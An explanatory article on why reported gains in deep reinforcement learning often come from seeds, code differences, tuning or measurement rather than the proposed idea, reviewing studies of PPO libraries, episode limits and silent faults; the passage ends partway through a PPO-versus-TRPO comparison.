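# Reproducibility in deep reinforcement learning: where reported performance gains come from

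## What deep reinforcement learning trains and how a gain is reported

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to play video games from raw pixels, make simulated bodies walk, play Go and, more recently, improve how language models reason. The field advances mostly by experiment. A typical paper proposes a change to a training method, shows a higher score than earlier methods, and attributes the gain to the change. From 2017 onward, researchers re-examined such gains and traced many of them to other causes.

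In reinforcement learning, "credit assignment" also means the problem an algorithm faces when a reward comes after many actions and it has to work out which of them led to the reward. In discussions of reproducibility, the phrase refers to researchers working out which part of a new method, or of the experiment around it, produced a higher score.

### The parts of a training run

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a small simulated maze that illustrates the basic terms. The agent is the program that moves through the maze, and the maze is its environment. At each step the agent observes a state, here its position, and chooses an action, here a move. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, and the return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted.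 In this maze each step of delay multiplies the final reward by 0.99, so an agent that needs 15 to 17 steps earns a return of about 0.84 to 0.86, and one that takes 200 earns about 0.13.

The policy maps each state to a choice of action, usually by giving each action a probability. For a small maze, the policy can be a table with an entry for every square. A simulated robot has too many possible states for a table, so deep RL uses a neural network as the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights. Many methods also train a value network, which predicts the return from a given state. In the maze, a square next to the goal has a value near 1 and a distant corner has a lower value. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, written $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*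 (Lehmann, 2024). A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average action in that state.

Before training, the researcher chooses hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices during training. A run is one complete training of one agent from one seed. Patterson and colleagues compare the combination of an algorithm and its hyperparameters to a subspecies of rat, and a trained agent to one rat. One run is not enough to judge an algorithm, just as one rat's time through a maze is not enough to judge its subspecies.

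### The policy gradient and the baseline function

A large family of deep RL methods improves the policy by following the policy gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the expected return. PPO and TRPO, two algorithms that limit how far the policy moves in one update, belong to this family. The policy gradient has the form

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(R_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

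Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ for the expected return, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $R_t$ for the return from step $t$ onward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The formula weights this direction by the return that followed, so actions that led to high returns become more likely. The algorithm subtracts the baseline function $b(s_t)$, which depends on the state, from the return.

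The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over every episode the policy could produce. Nobody can compute that average directly. With four possible moves at each step, even 15 steps in a maze allow more than a billion sequences, and in most tasks the algorithm has no access to the rules that determine how the environment responds. The formula contains no derivative of those rules, however, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient by running the policy and averaging over the sampled episodes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm that does this, in three steps: sample an episode, compute the return from each time step, and update the weights. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, put the usual sample at about 2,000 steps of experience per update, which makes the estimate noisy.

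A small example shows why the gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose the agent stands at a fork in the maze and goes left or right with equal probability. Left leads to a return of 0.86 and right to 0.84. A single weight controls the choice, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Without a baseline function, a visit to the fork yields either 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43 or 0.84 × (−0.5) = −0.42. The average is 0.005, a slight push to the left, which is correct. But each sample is about 85 times as large as that average, and half of them point the wrong way. The algorithm would need about 7,200 visits to bring the standard error of its estimate down to the size of the gradient.

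Subtracting 0.85, the average return at the fork, from each return gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for left and −0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.005 for right, so every sample now equals the true gradient. In real tasks the samples still vary after the subtraction, because the return varies even after the same action in the same state.

Statisticians separate two kinds of error in an estimate: bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is scatter from sample to sample. At the fork the subtraction removed the variance and added no bias. The second half of that holds for any function of the state. *KL for a KL* (2026) contains a short proof, which looks at the average of the subtracted term over the policy's actions:

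$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof depends on moving $b(s)$ outside the sum, which is possible only because $b(s)$ is the same for every action. A baseline that depended on the action would need a correction term to avoid bias.

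Most methods use the value network as the baseline function, which is convenient but does not, in general, give the least variance. *Beyond Variance Reduction* (2020) shows that, for a constant subtracted from the return of a whole episode, the variance is lowest when the constant is an average of the returns that gives more weight to episodes with larger log-probability gradients. At the fork both gradients have the same size, so the two choices coincide. Having some baseline function still makes a large difference in practice. Ilyas and colleagues found that agents without one reached almost ten times less reward.

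The word "baseline" has a second, unrelated meaning in the same literature: an older or simpler method that researchers compare with a new one. A paper that proposes a new baseline function can therefore also use "baselines" for the methods it is compared with. The terms "baseline function" and "comparison method" distinguish the two meanings.

### Why two runs of the same method differ

As Patterson and colleagues put it, a deep RL agent "generates its own training data". In supervised learning, where a network learns from worked examples, the data set stays the same whatever the network does. An RL agent that happens to turn into a dead end learns from that experience, which changes where it goes next and so what data it collects. Two agents that differ slightly at the start can therefore end up with quite different data and policies.

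Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called this the cascading effect and measured it on the Atari game Breakout. They used deep Q-learning, in which the network predicts the return of each action and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest predicted return. They first controlled every source of randomness in the program, then let one source vary at a time and trained five agents for 20 million steps in each condition.

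| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor (GPU) | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |
| Which past experience each update used | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |

The GPU row is the most striking because the algorithm, seeds and starting weights were identical, yet tiny differences in arithmetic grew into a spread of 12%. The order of the rows is less reliable, since each row is based on five runs, and Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the spread from initial weights and the spread from exploration.

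Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) made a larger comparison in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training 100 agents or networks per task. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the task's score range. In their supervised tasks, all image recognition, the gap never exceeded 5%. Over 21 simulated control tasks, it averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four algorithms they compared on those tasks. Part of the contrast may come from the choice of supervised tasks. One was handwritten digit recognition, where almost every network scores close to the maximum, leaving little room for variation.

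### The usual results table

Two families of benchmark tasks dominate the older literature. In the MuJoCo tasks, the policy controls the joints of a body in a physics simulator. The bodies range from the Hopper, with 11 numbers for the state and 3 for the action, to the Humanoid, with 376 and 17. In the Atari tasks, the agent plays 1980s video games from the screen image.

A typical paper trains each method a few times on each task, often five. The results table has a row per task and a column per method, with the mean score in each cell. A plot shows the mean return over training, with a shaded band for the standard deviation or standard error.

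The band around a mean learning curve does not show how the individual runs are distributed. The standard error measures uncertainty in the mean, so it shrinks as runs are added even if the runs remain just as scattered. A standard deviation band can also mislead. On the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% of Tanaka and Mahmood's PPO runs failed outright, but the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach the cluster of failures near zero. On such a task, no single run follows the mean curve.

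### Five other places a gain can come from

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists "failure to identify the sources of empirical gains" among four bad habits of the field. One of its examples, from outside RL, is a study by Melis and colleagues. They showed that a series of gains credited to complex new network designs came from better hyperparameter tuning, and that a design hardly changed since 1997 did best when it was tuned as carefully as the others. In deep RL, a gain can come from five sources besides the idea in the paper's title.

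- The code may contain code-level optimizations, changes to the algorithm that the paper mentions in passing or leaves out.
- Researchers may spend more effort on tuning the hyperparameters of their own method than on those of the older one.
- The seeds may have been lucky. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts a price on ruling this out: where runs of one method scatter with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, confirming a true gain of 5 points takes about 16 runs per method, and confirming a gain of 2 points takes about 99.
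- The comparison method may have run with a bug, with unsuitable settings or with too little training.
- The measurement may favour one side. In the Breakout experiment the five agents with different initial weights averaged 108.6 at the end of training, but 131.2 if each agent counted with its best moment. Scoring a new method by its best moments and an old one by its final scores would produce a gain of 21% out of nothing.

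The standard way to separate the causes of a gain is an ablation, in which researchers remove or switch one component at a time and measure the effect. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend ablations but note that they can require too much computing and are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. An ablation of the proposed idea also doesn't rule out tuning or luck as causes of the gain unless the researchers retune each variant and run it with enough seeds.

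### Three senses of reproducibility

Researchers use "reproducible" for at least three achievements, and each supports a different conclusion.

The narrowest form of reproducibility is repeating a run exactly, which Nagarajan and colleagues call replicability. It requires the same code, seed, hardware and software. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs with the same seed all ended with a return of 18.43 and identical network weights. Fixing the seed alone does not guarantee this. In *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), which applies PPO to investment portfolios, repeated runs with one seed on one device returned anywhere from 83.1% below to 306.7% above the benchmark on test data. That spread was about 70% of the range across all 100 seeds in the study. The seed fixed the initial weights but not the order in which the GPU did its arithmetic. Enforcing that order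 makes runs repeatable but slower. Nagarajan and colleagues also ran one fully controlled program on two machines and got different learning curves.

Repeating a run exactly helps find bugs and check that a published number came from the published code. It is not evidence that a method works, because a run that did well by chance will do just as well when repeated exactly.

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. In *GzDRL*, five seeds gave a mean score of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, so a single run of a rival method that scored 19 would be little evidence that the rival was better. But new seeds don't change the code, the tuning or the comparison method, so a gain that comes from any of those will reappear every time.

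The widest sense of reproducibility is reaching the same conclusion with new code written from the description of the method. Success is good evidence that the described idea is enough to produce the gain, but failure is harder to interpret. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports difficulty reproducing an earlier paper's results and attributes it mainly to the lack of seeds in the original code, a different implementation of the underlying geometry, and different versions of the software libraries. The missing seeds rule out an exact repeat, but a robust gain should persist when the seed changes. If the other two differences explain the gap, part of the original result depended on details of the code.

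## Re-running the same algorithm with other seeds and other code

A simple check on a published gain is to retrain the same algorithm and change only the seed or only the code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, posted in 2017 and presented at AAAI in 2018) did both and became the standard reference on the subject. It tested four algorithms on the MuJoCo tasks Hopper, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d. The algorithms were TRPO, PPO, DDPG (which trains a network to score actions and shifts the policy towards actions with higher scores) and ACKTR (which rescales each policy update by an estimate of curvature).

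### Ten runs of TRPO in two groups

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two mean learning curves were clearly different, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. This is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution, which they did. If the curves had been labeled as two different algorithms, most readers would have accepted one as better.

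*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), a workshop paper by some of the same authors, reports the same p-value and t-statistic for HalfCheetah, so the two papers probably describe one experiment. The workshop paper also reports splitting ten runs on Hopper, where the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.18).

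The HalfCheetah comparison gave a p-value of 0.0016. A well-calibrated test gives a p-value that low for only about one in 600 random splits of identically configured runs, and ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways. Either the split was unusual, or the test, which the team averaged over the whole of training, exaggerated the gap. The experiment shows that two five-run averages of one algorithm can look like results from two different algorithms, but not how often this happens.

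Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only the best few of several runs, or averaged fewer than five. Islam and colleagues note that some public codebases included a routine to search for the best seed. A large difference in means can also be too uncertain to show which algorithm is better. On Walker2d, ACKTR's mean return was 44% above DDPG's, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

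### One algorithm in several codebases

Henderson and colleagues then kept the algorithm and the main settings the same and changed the code. They trained three public versions of TRPO and three of DDPG for 2 million steps, five runs each. The scores below are for the default network, which has two hidden layers of 64 units. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Algorithm and code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
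|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original 2015 code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG, rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

The size of PPO's advantage over TRPO on HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on which TRPO implementation is used. The PPO in OpenAI Baselines, a library of reference implementations, scored 2,201 ± 323. That is almost eleven times the score of the same library's TRPO, but only 262 points above the original TRPO code, a lead smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 350).

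The TRPO version that barely learned on HalfCheetah had the highest mean on Hopper, so none of the three versions is simply broken. The table also doesn't separate the effects of code from those of tuning, because Henderson and colleagues gave every codebase the same hyperparameters, which may have suited some better than others. The codebases also differed in ways the shared settings didn't cover, such as the optimizer that trains the value network. Henderson and colleagues advised that any new implementation of a comparison method should first match the results of the original code.

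### Differential testing of five PPO libraries

Researchers often did not follow that advice. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. Some used a library's version in place of the original, and others switched versions between experiments.

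Hundal and colleagues checked the assumption using differential testing, a method from software engineering. The tester gives the same input to two programs that should behave identically and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or follows a different specification. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, which suits deep RL, where nobody knows what score a correct implementation should reach. The method cannot catch an error that both programs share. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), which applies differential testing to whole training runs, reports that adding versions that differ in other respects can expose faults the original pair missed.

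The same deep RL program gives different scores with different seeds. Hundal and colleagues therefore treated the hyperparameters as the input and the distribution of scores over several runs as the output, and used bootstrap intervals to express the uncertainty.

One study first compared five implementations of deep Q-learning on three Atari games. Their learning curves differed widely, possibly because of differences in how the code handles exploration. In deep Q-learning, the agent takes random actions with a probability that falls during training. Stable Baselines3, a popular library, starts lowering this probability immediately, while Google's Dopamine library waits until much later, so the two agents explore for different lengths of time.

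The main experiment tested PPO in five libraries: OpenAI Baselines (the original implementation), Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Hundal and colleagues set the hyperparameters to match the original paper and trained each implementation five times on each of 56 Atari games, for 1,400 runs. The whole study used about 10,000 GPU hours. They converted each run's score to a scale on which random play is 0 and a professional human tester is 1, and called a run superhuman if it scored above 1.

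Agents trained with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, while those trained with RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. On Breakout, the first three libraries averaged between 407 and 418 points, while Tianshou averaged 20.4 and RLlib 1.9.

RLlib's agents seem to have learned very little. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, they averaged −19.9. Hundal and colleagues did not find the cause, and they acknowledge that they may have misconfigured RLlib.

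Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository. The published scores suggest that a script may have recorded the training rewards, which for Atari agents are usually clipped to −1, 0 or +1, instead of the game's own points. In Pong and Freeway, where each scoring event is worth one point and clipping changes nothing, Tianshou's agents matched the stronger libraries (20.8 in Pong, against 20.5 to 20.9). In Bowling they averaged exactly 10.0, against 49 to 60, as if each of the game's ten frames had counted for one point. Hundal and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but if it is right, Tianshou's agents may have played far better than the comparison indicates.

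### An episode limit behind three of nine differences

Across all 56 games, none of the three stronger libraries was better than the others. Hundal and colleagues then compared the three on each game separately with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), a test of whether several groups could share the same mean. The libraries differed at the 5% level in nine games.

To find the causes, they read the source code, removed one difference at a time and trained again. Three differences stood out:

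- **Episode length.** Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stop an Atari episode after 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes of play. OpenAI Baselines relied on an older environment library that allowed longer episodes.
- **Gradient clipping.** Training code commonly shrinks an update when the gradient is too large. OpenAI Baselines does this with a TensorFlow function and the other two with a PyTorch function, and the two functions work differently.
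- **Gradient averaging.** OpenAI Baselines averages gradients over several parallel processes, and the other two do not.

Switching off gradient clipping in all three libraries did not remove the differences, nor did switching off gradient averaging in OpenAI Baselines. Setting the same episode limit removed them in three games. Each score in the table is a mean over five runs.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | OpenAI Baselines, original limit | OpenAI Baselines, 108,000 frames | p before | p after |
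|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.11 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 0.009 | 1.00 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
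| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.022 | 0.013 |

The longer episode limit more than doubled the score in Atlantis but lowered it by about ten points in Double Dunk and Tennis. A paper that compared a new method built on OpenAI Baselines with PPO from CleanRL could have reported a 120% gain on Atlantis that came entirely from the episode limit.

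The results in the other six games remain unexplained. They probably do not share a cause, since the outlier is OpenAI Baselines in Chopper Command but Stable Baselines3 in Gopher. After Hundal and colleagues reported the results, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more differences, in how time limits are handled and how value updates are clipped. Either could be responsible, but Hundal and colleagues did not test them in the study.

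### How many of the nine differences are real

If the libraries did not differ, testing 56 games at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average (56 × 0.05 = 2.8). Hundal and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. If the three libraries were identical and the tests independent, nine or more significant results would occur in about one study in 500. So at least some of the nine differences are real, but the count alone doesn't show which.

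The Bonferroni correction, a strict one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0009. Four games (Atlantis, Double Dunk, Chopper Command and Krull) meet this threshold before the change in episode length, and only Chopper Command does after it. The two rounds of tests were also not independent, since both use the same means for Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL. If Stable Baselines3 had five unlucky runs on Gopher, those runs would produce a significant result in both rounds, whatever happened to OpenAI Baselines.

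A test based on five runs per game can also miss real differences. On Kangaroo, Stable Baselines3 averaged 8,087, compared with 4,623 and 4,368 for the other two implementations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

The evidence on the episode limit is much stronger than the count of nine differences. When Hundal and colleagues changed that setting alone, the Atlantis score fell from 2.1 million to the level of the other libraries, which would not have happened if the difference were a false alarm. They also argue for testing on many games, because any of the published five-game subsets of Atari would have missed six of the nine differences.

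### A repeat of Islam and colleagues with other code

Hundal and colleagues next asked whether changing the implementation can change a study's conclusions. They chose the paper by Islam and colleagues because it described its settings in detail and more than 300 later papers cite it. Islam and colleagues had looked for good DDPG settings on HalfCheetah, using DDPG code released with another algorithm, Q-Prop. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with the Stable Baselines3 implementation of DDPG, again with five runs per setting.

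| Setting | Islam and colleagues | Hundal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 400 and 300 units clearly best | 400 and 300 no better than 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | No rescaling clearly best | No setting better than the others |
| Batch size | 128 best | 128 best |

Two of the three recommendations did not hold in the new runs. Hundal and colleagues attribute this to the implementation, but they can't separate the effect of new code from the effect of new seeds because they compared their curves only with the published ones. Re-running the original code with new seeds would have shown how much the results vary when only the seed changes, and for DDPG they may vary a lot. Islam and colleagues had themselves found that two groups of five DDPG runs with the same tuned settings gave different average curves.

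In the network experiment, Islam and colleagues list their smallest two-layer network as having 64 units in each layer, while Hundal and colleagues tested one with 100, which may be harder to beat. Hundal and colleagues also found no clear winner with five runs, which is weaker evidence of a conflict than a different winner would be. The repeat is good evidence that Islam and colleagues' recommendations for network size and reward scale are not safe to use with other code, but weaker evidence that the code is the reason the results differed.

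### Rankings within one library

In most papers, an algorithm's absolute score matters less than which algorithm wins. *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, examines this ranking for PPO and two successors of DDPG, TD3 and SAC. It covers three libraries (Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL), eight MuJoCo tasks, four sets of hyperparameters and five seeds, for a total of 1,440 runs.

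Individual scores often differed between libraries even with the same hyperparameters. Of the outcomes, 39% agreed with the results in the original papers, 32% were worse and 30% were better, although the thesis used a newer version of the simulator. The ranking of the three algorithms was more stable. When all the libraries used the same hyperparameters, the ranking was mostly the same in each, with exceptions chiefly on Swimmer and Walker2d. When each library used its own defaults, the ranking arguably changed in half of the experiments.

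The libraries' default settings differ. TD3 starts learning after 100 steps of experience in Stable Baselines3, but after 25,000 in CleanRL and TorchRL. Stable Baselines3 also uses a larger default network for TD3. The code differs too. When an episode stops at the time limit, PPO in Stable Baselines3 and TorchRL adds the value network's prediction of the remaining reward, while CleanRL treats the stop as the real end of the episode. Janssens suspects that this difference explains a consistent gap between the libraries on one pendulum task, but did not test each difference separately.

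Janssens judged the rankings mainly by looking at curves and confidence intervals from five seeds, and gave no number for "mostly preserved". Still, the result is consistent with that of Hundal and colleagues. An algorithm's score can change a lot from one library to another, but the order of algorithms within one library usually holds if the settings are shared. A comparison is therefore most likely to mislead when the new method and the method it is compared with come from different codebases. Using one library for both removes many of the differences, but a bug could still affect only one of the two algorithms.

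### Comparing two records of one run

Comparing final scores can reveal only differences larger than the scatter between seeds. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such comparisons miss. Many systems run the environment in a separate process or on a separate machine from the trainer, the program that updates the policy. Gou and Lu deliberately corrupted the data passing between the two on four simulated tasks, using the Stable Baselines3 implementation of PPO. They replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros or outdated values, rounded them, or invented episode endings.

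Researchers commonly rely on two checks. One is whether the learning curve rises by a set amount, and the other is whether the final return lies within three standard deviations of the mean of ten fault-free runs with other seeds. When faults affected up to 10% of the values, the first check caught at most one faulty run in ten. The second caught at most 21% unless every value was corrupted. On HalfCheetah, changing a single value shifted the final return by a median of 85 points, which is within the normal variation between fault-free seeds (a standard deviation of 146).

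Gou and Lu then kept two records of every step, one at the environment and one at the trainer, and compared them. This is differential testing within a single run, so randomness between runs doesn't affect the comparison. It caught all 585 corrupted runs on the three tasks where they used it, and identified the first wrong value in each. On the pendulum task, it increased training time by a median of 3%.

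Most of the corrupted runs still produced good policies. Of the 728 that passed both common checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free mean. The faults are a greater danger to the reported numbers. When Gou and Lu replaced every reward with zero on the pendulum task, the logged return was 0, the best possible score there, while the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. They also found that one mode of version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used environment library, left the first reward out of the recorded return for every episode except each environment's first. If such a fault affected only one of two methods in a comparison, it would look like a difference between the methods.

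The step-by-step record covers only what passes between the environment and the trainer, not how the trainer calculates its updates. It also would not have revealed the episode limit in OpenAI Baselines, because the environment and the trainer would both have recorded the episode as still going. Finding differences of either kind still requires comparing separate implementations.

### What a fixed seed achieves

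Repeating a training run exactly takes more than one fixed seed. For their Breakout experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source of randomness, such as exploratory actions and the choice of past experience, its own random number generator with its own seed. They also switched the GPU to deterministic arithmetic and checked during training that separate runs had identical weights. They achieved exact repetition in PyTorch but not in TensorFlow, where they could not make the GPU deterministic.

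Shared seeds quickly become less useful once anything differs between runs. In one condition, Nagarajan and colleagues made the game random by giving it a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action. The five agents shared their starting weights and every other seed, yet their final scores had a standard deviation of 38% of the mean. Once two agents are in different positions, the same exploratory action at the same step has a different effect.

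In large systems that split the work over many processors, timing is another source of randomness. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) studied IMPALA, in which processes called actors play the game while another process, the learner, updates the policy. The learner sends out new weights whenever they are ready, so the policy can change while an actor is partway through a sequence of moves. In a test set up to magnify the effect, the policy changed 12 or 13 times on average during a 240-step sequence. With a one-second pause after each learner update, the policy changed about once. The learning curves over ten seeds were clearly different, even though the hyperparameters were exactly the same.

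When the actors and the learner run asynchronously, the speed of the hardware acts as a hidden hyperparameter that no seed controls. Huang and colleagues fixed this by making them wait for each other, so that each update uses data from a known version of the policy. Their learning curves were then consistent between one GPU and eight. The waiting did not reduce performance on Atari. Their version of IMPALA reached a median of about 165% of the human score, the same as one established implementation and above the 140% of another.

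Robotics simulators have a similar timing problem when the policy and the simulation run as separate programs that exchange messages, because an action may arrive several physics steps late. The simulator in *GzDRL* runs both in a single process and applies each action at the next physics step. As a result, its same-seed PPO runs matched at every saved checkpoint. Runs with different seeds did not match at any checkpoint, and their final returns had a spread of 7%.

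The same-seed runs would appear in a results table as 18.43 ± 0.00. The zero is misleading because all five runs produced the same trained agent. Comparing algorithms requires the spread across different seeds.

When Gou and Lu moved the environments to a second computer, the simulator's results differed in the last binary digit at the first step, and the same seed led to different final weights. On a single machine, though, exact repetition is a strict test of changes that should have no effect. Gou and Lu moved 16 environments out of the trainer's process and trained again with the same seeds, and the final weights were byte-identical in all nine pairs of runs.

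## PPO against TRPO: a new objective or nine changes in the code

Most of the library differences in the previous section were accidental. Programmers also change an algorithm on purpose to raise its score, and the paper may mention the change only in passing. The best-known study of such changes compares PPO (proximal policy optimization) with its predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy optimization).

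In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented PPO as a simpler replacement for TRPO. They trained it for one million steps on seven MuJoCo tasks, with three seeds each, and reported that it beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of them. The new idea was clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. In a separate test, they scored variants of the objective on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best penalty-based alternative averaged 0.74, and an objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

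In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed most of PPO's lead over TRPO to changes in PPO's code other than clipping. They were testing many researchers' conclusion that clipping explained the lead.

### How each algorithm limits an update

A batch of experience gives reliable information only about policies close to the one that collected it. If an update moves the policy too far, the estimated advantages no longer apply and performance can collapse. Both algorithms therefore limit the change. For each action in the batch, both divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one:

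$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This probability ratio, $r_t$, is 1 if the new policy is as likely as the old one to take the action. PPO and TRPO both try to raise the average of $r_t \hat{A}_t$, where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. Without a limit, this objective rewards making good actions as likely as possible.

TRPO sets the limit as a constraint:

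$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right] \le \delta$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that a strong enough penalty on the largest KL in any state guarantees that an update never lowers the expected return. The proof assumes exact advantages. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the penalty coefficient it requires is about 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the policy would barely move. The practical algorithm instead constrains the average KL, a change the proof does not cover. It finds a direction with the conjugate gradient method, then shortens the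 step until the constraint holds. The 2015 experiments limited the average KL to δ = 0.01.

PPO puts the limit inside the objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}\big(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. With that value, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2 for an action with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. PPO can optimize this objective with ordinary gradient steps, so it is simpler than TRPO and takes less computation.

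At the fork in the maze, the agent turns left with probability 0.5, and left is the better choice. With δ = 0.01, TRPO can raise that probability to about 0.57 in one update. PPO's objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.60, where the ratio is 1.2.

### The first gradient step is always unclipped

PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch. The standard MuJoCo settings split 2,048 timesteps of experience into 32 minibatches and go through them ten times, for 320 gradient steps. At the first gradient step, the new policy is identical to the old one, so every probability ratio is 1. This is inside the clipping range, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient.

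Schulman and colleagues noted in the PPO paper that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at the old policy. Engstrom and colleagues concluded from this that clipping does not affect the size of the first step, which depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. That step can move the policy well outside the clipping range.

Suppose the advantages at the fork are +1 for left and −1 for right, and the weight that controls the choice starts at 0. The gradient is then 0.5. A learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight to 0.25 and the probability of left to 0.56, a ratio of 1.12. A learning rate of 4 moves the weight to 2 and the probability to 0.88, a ratio of 1.76. At that ratio, clipping makes the gradient zero for both actions, so the objective neither pushes the policy further nor brings it back.

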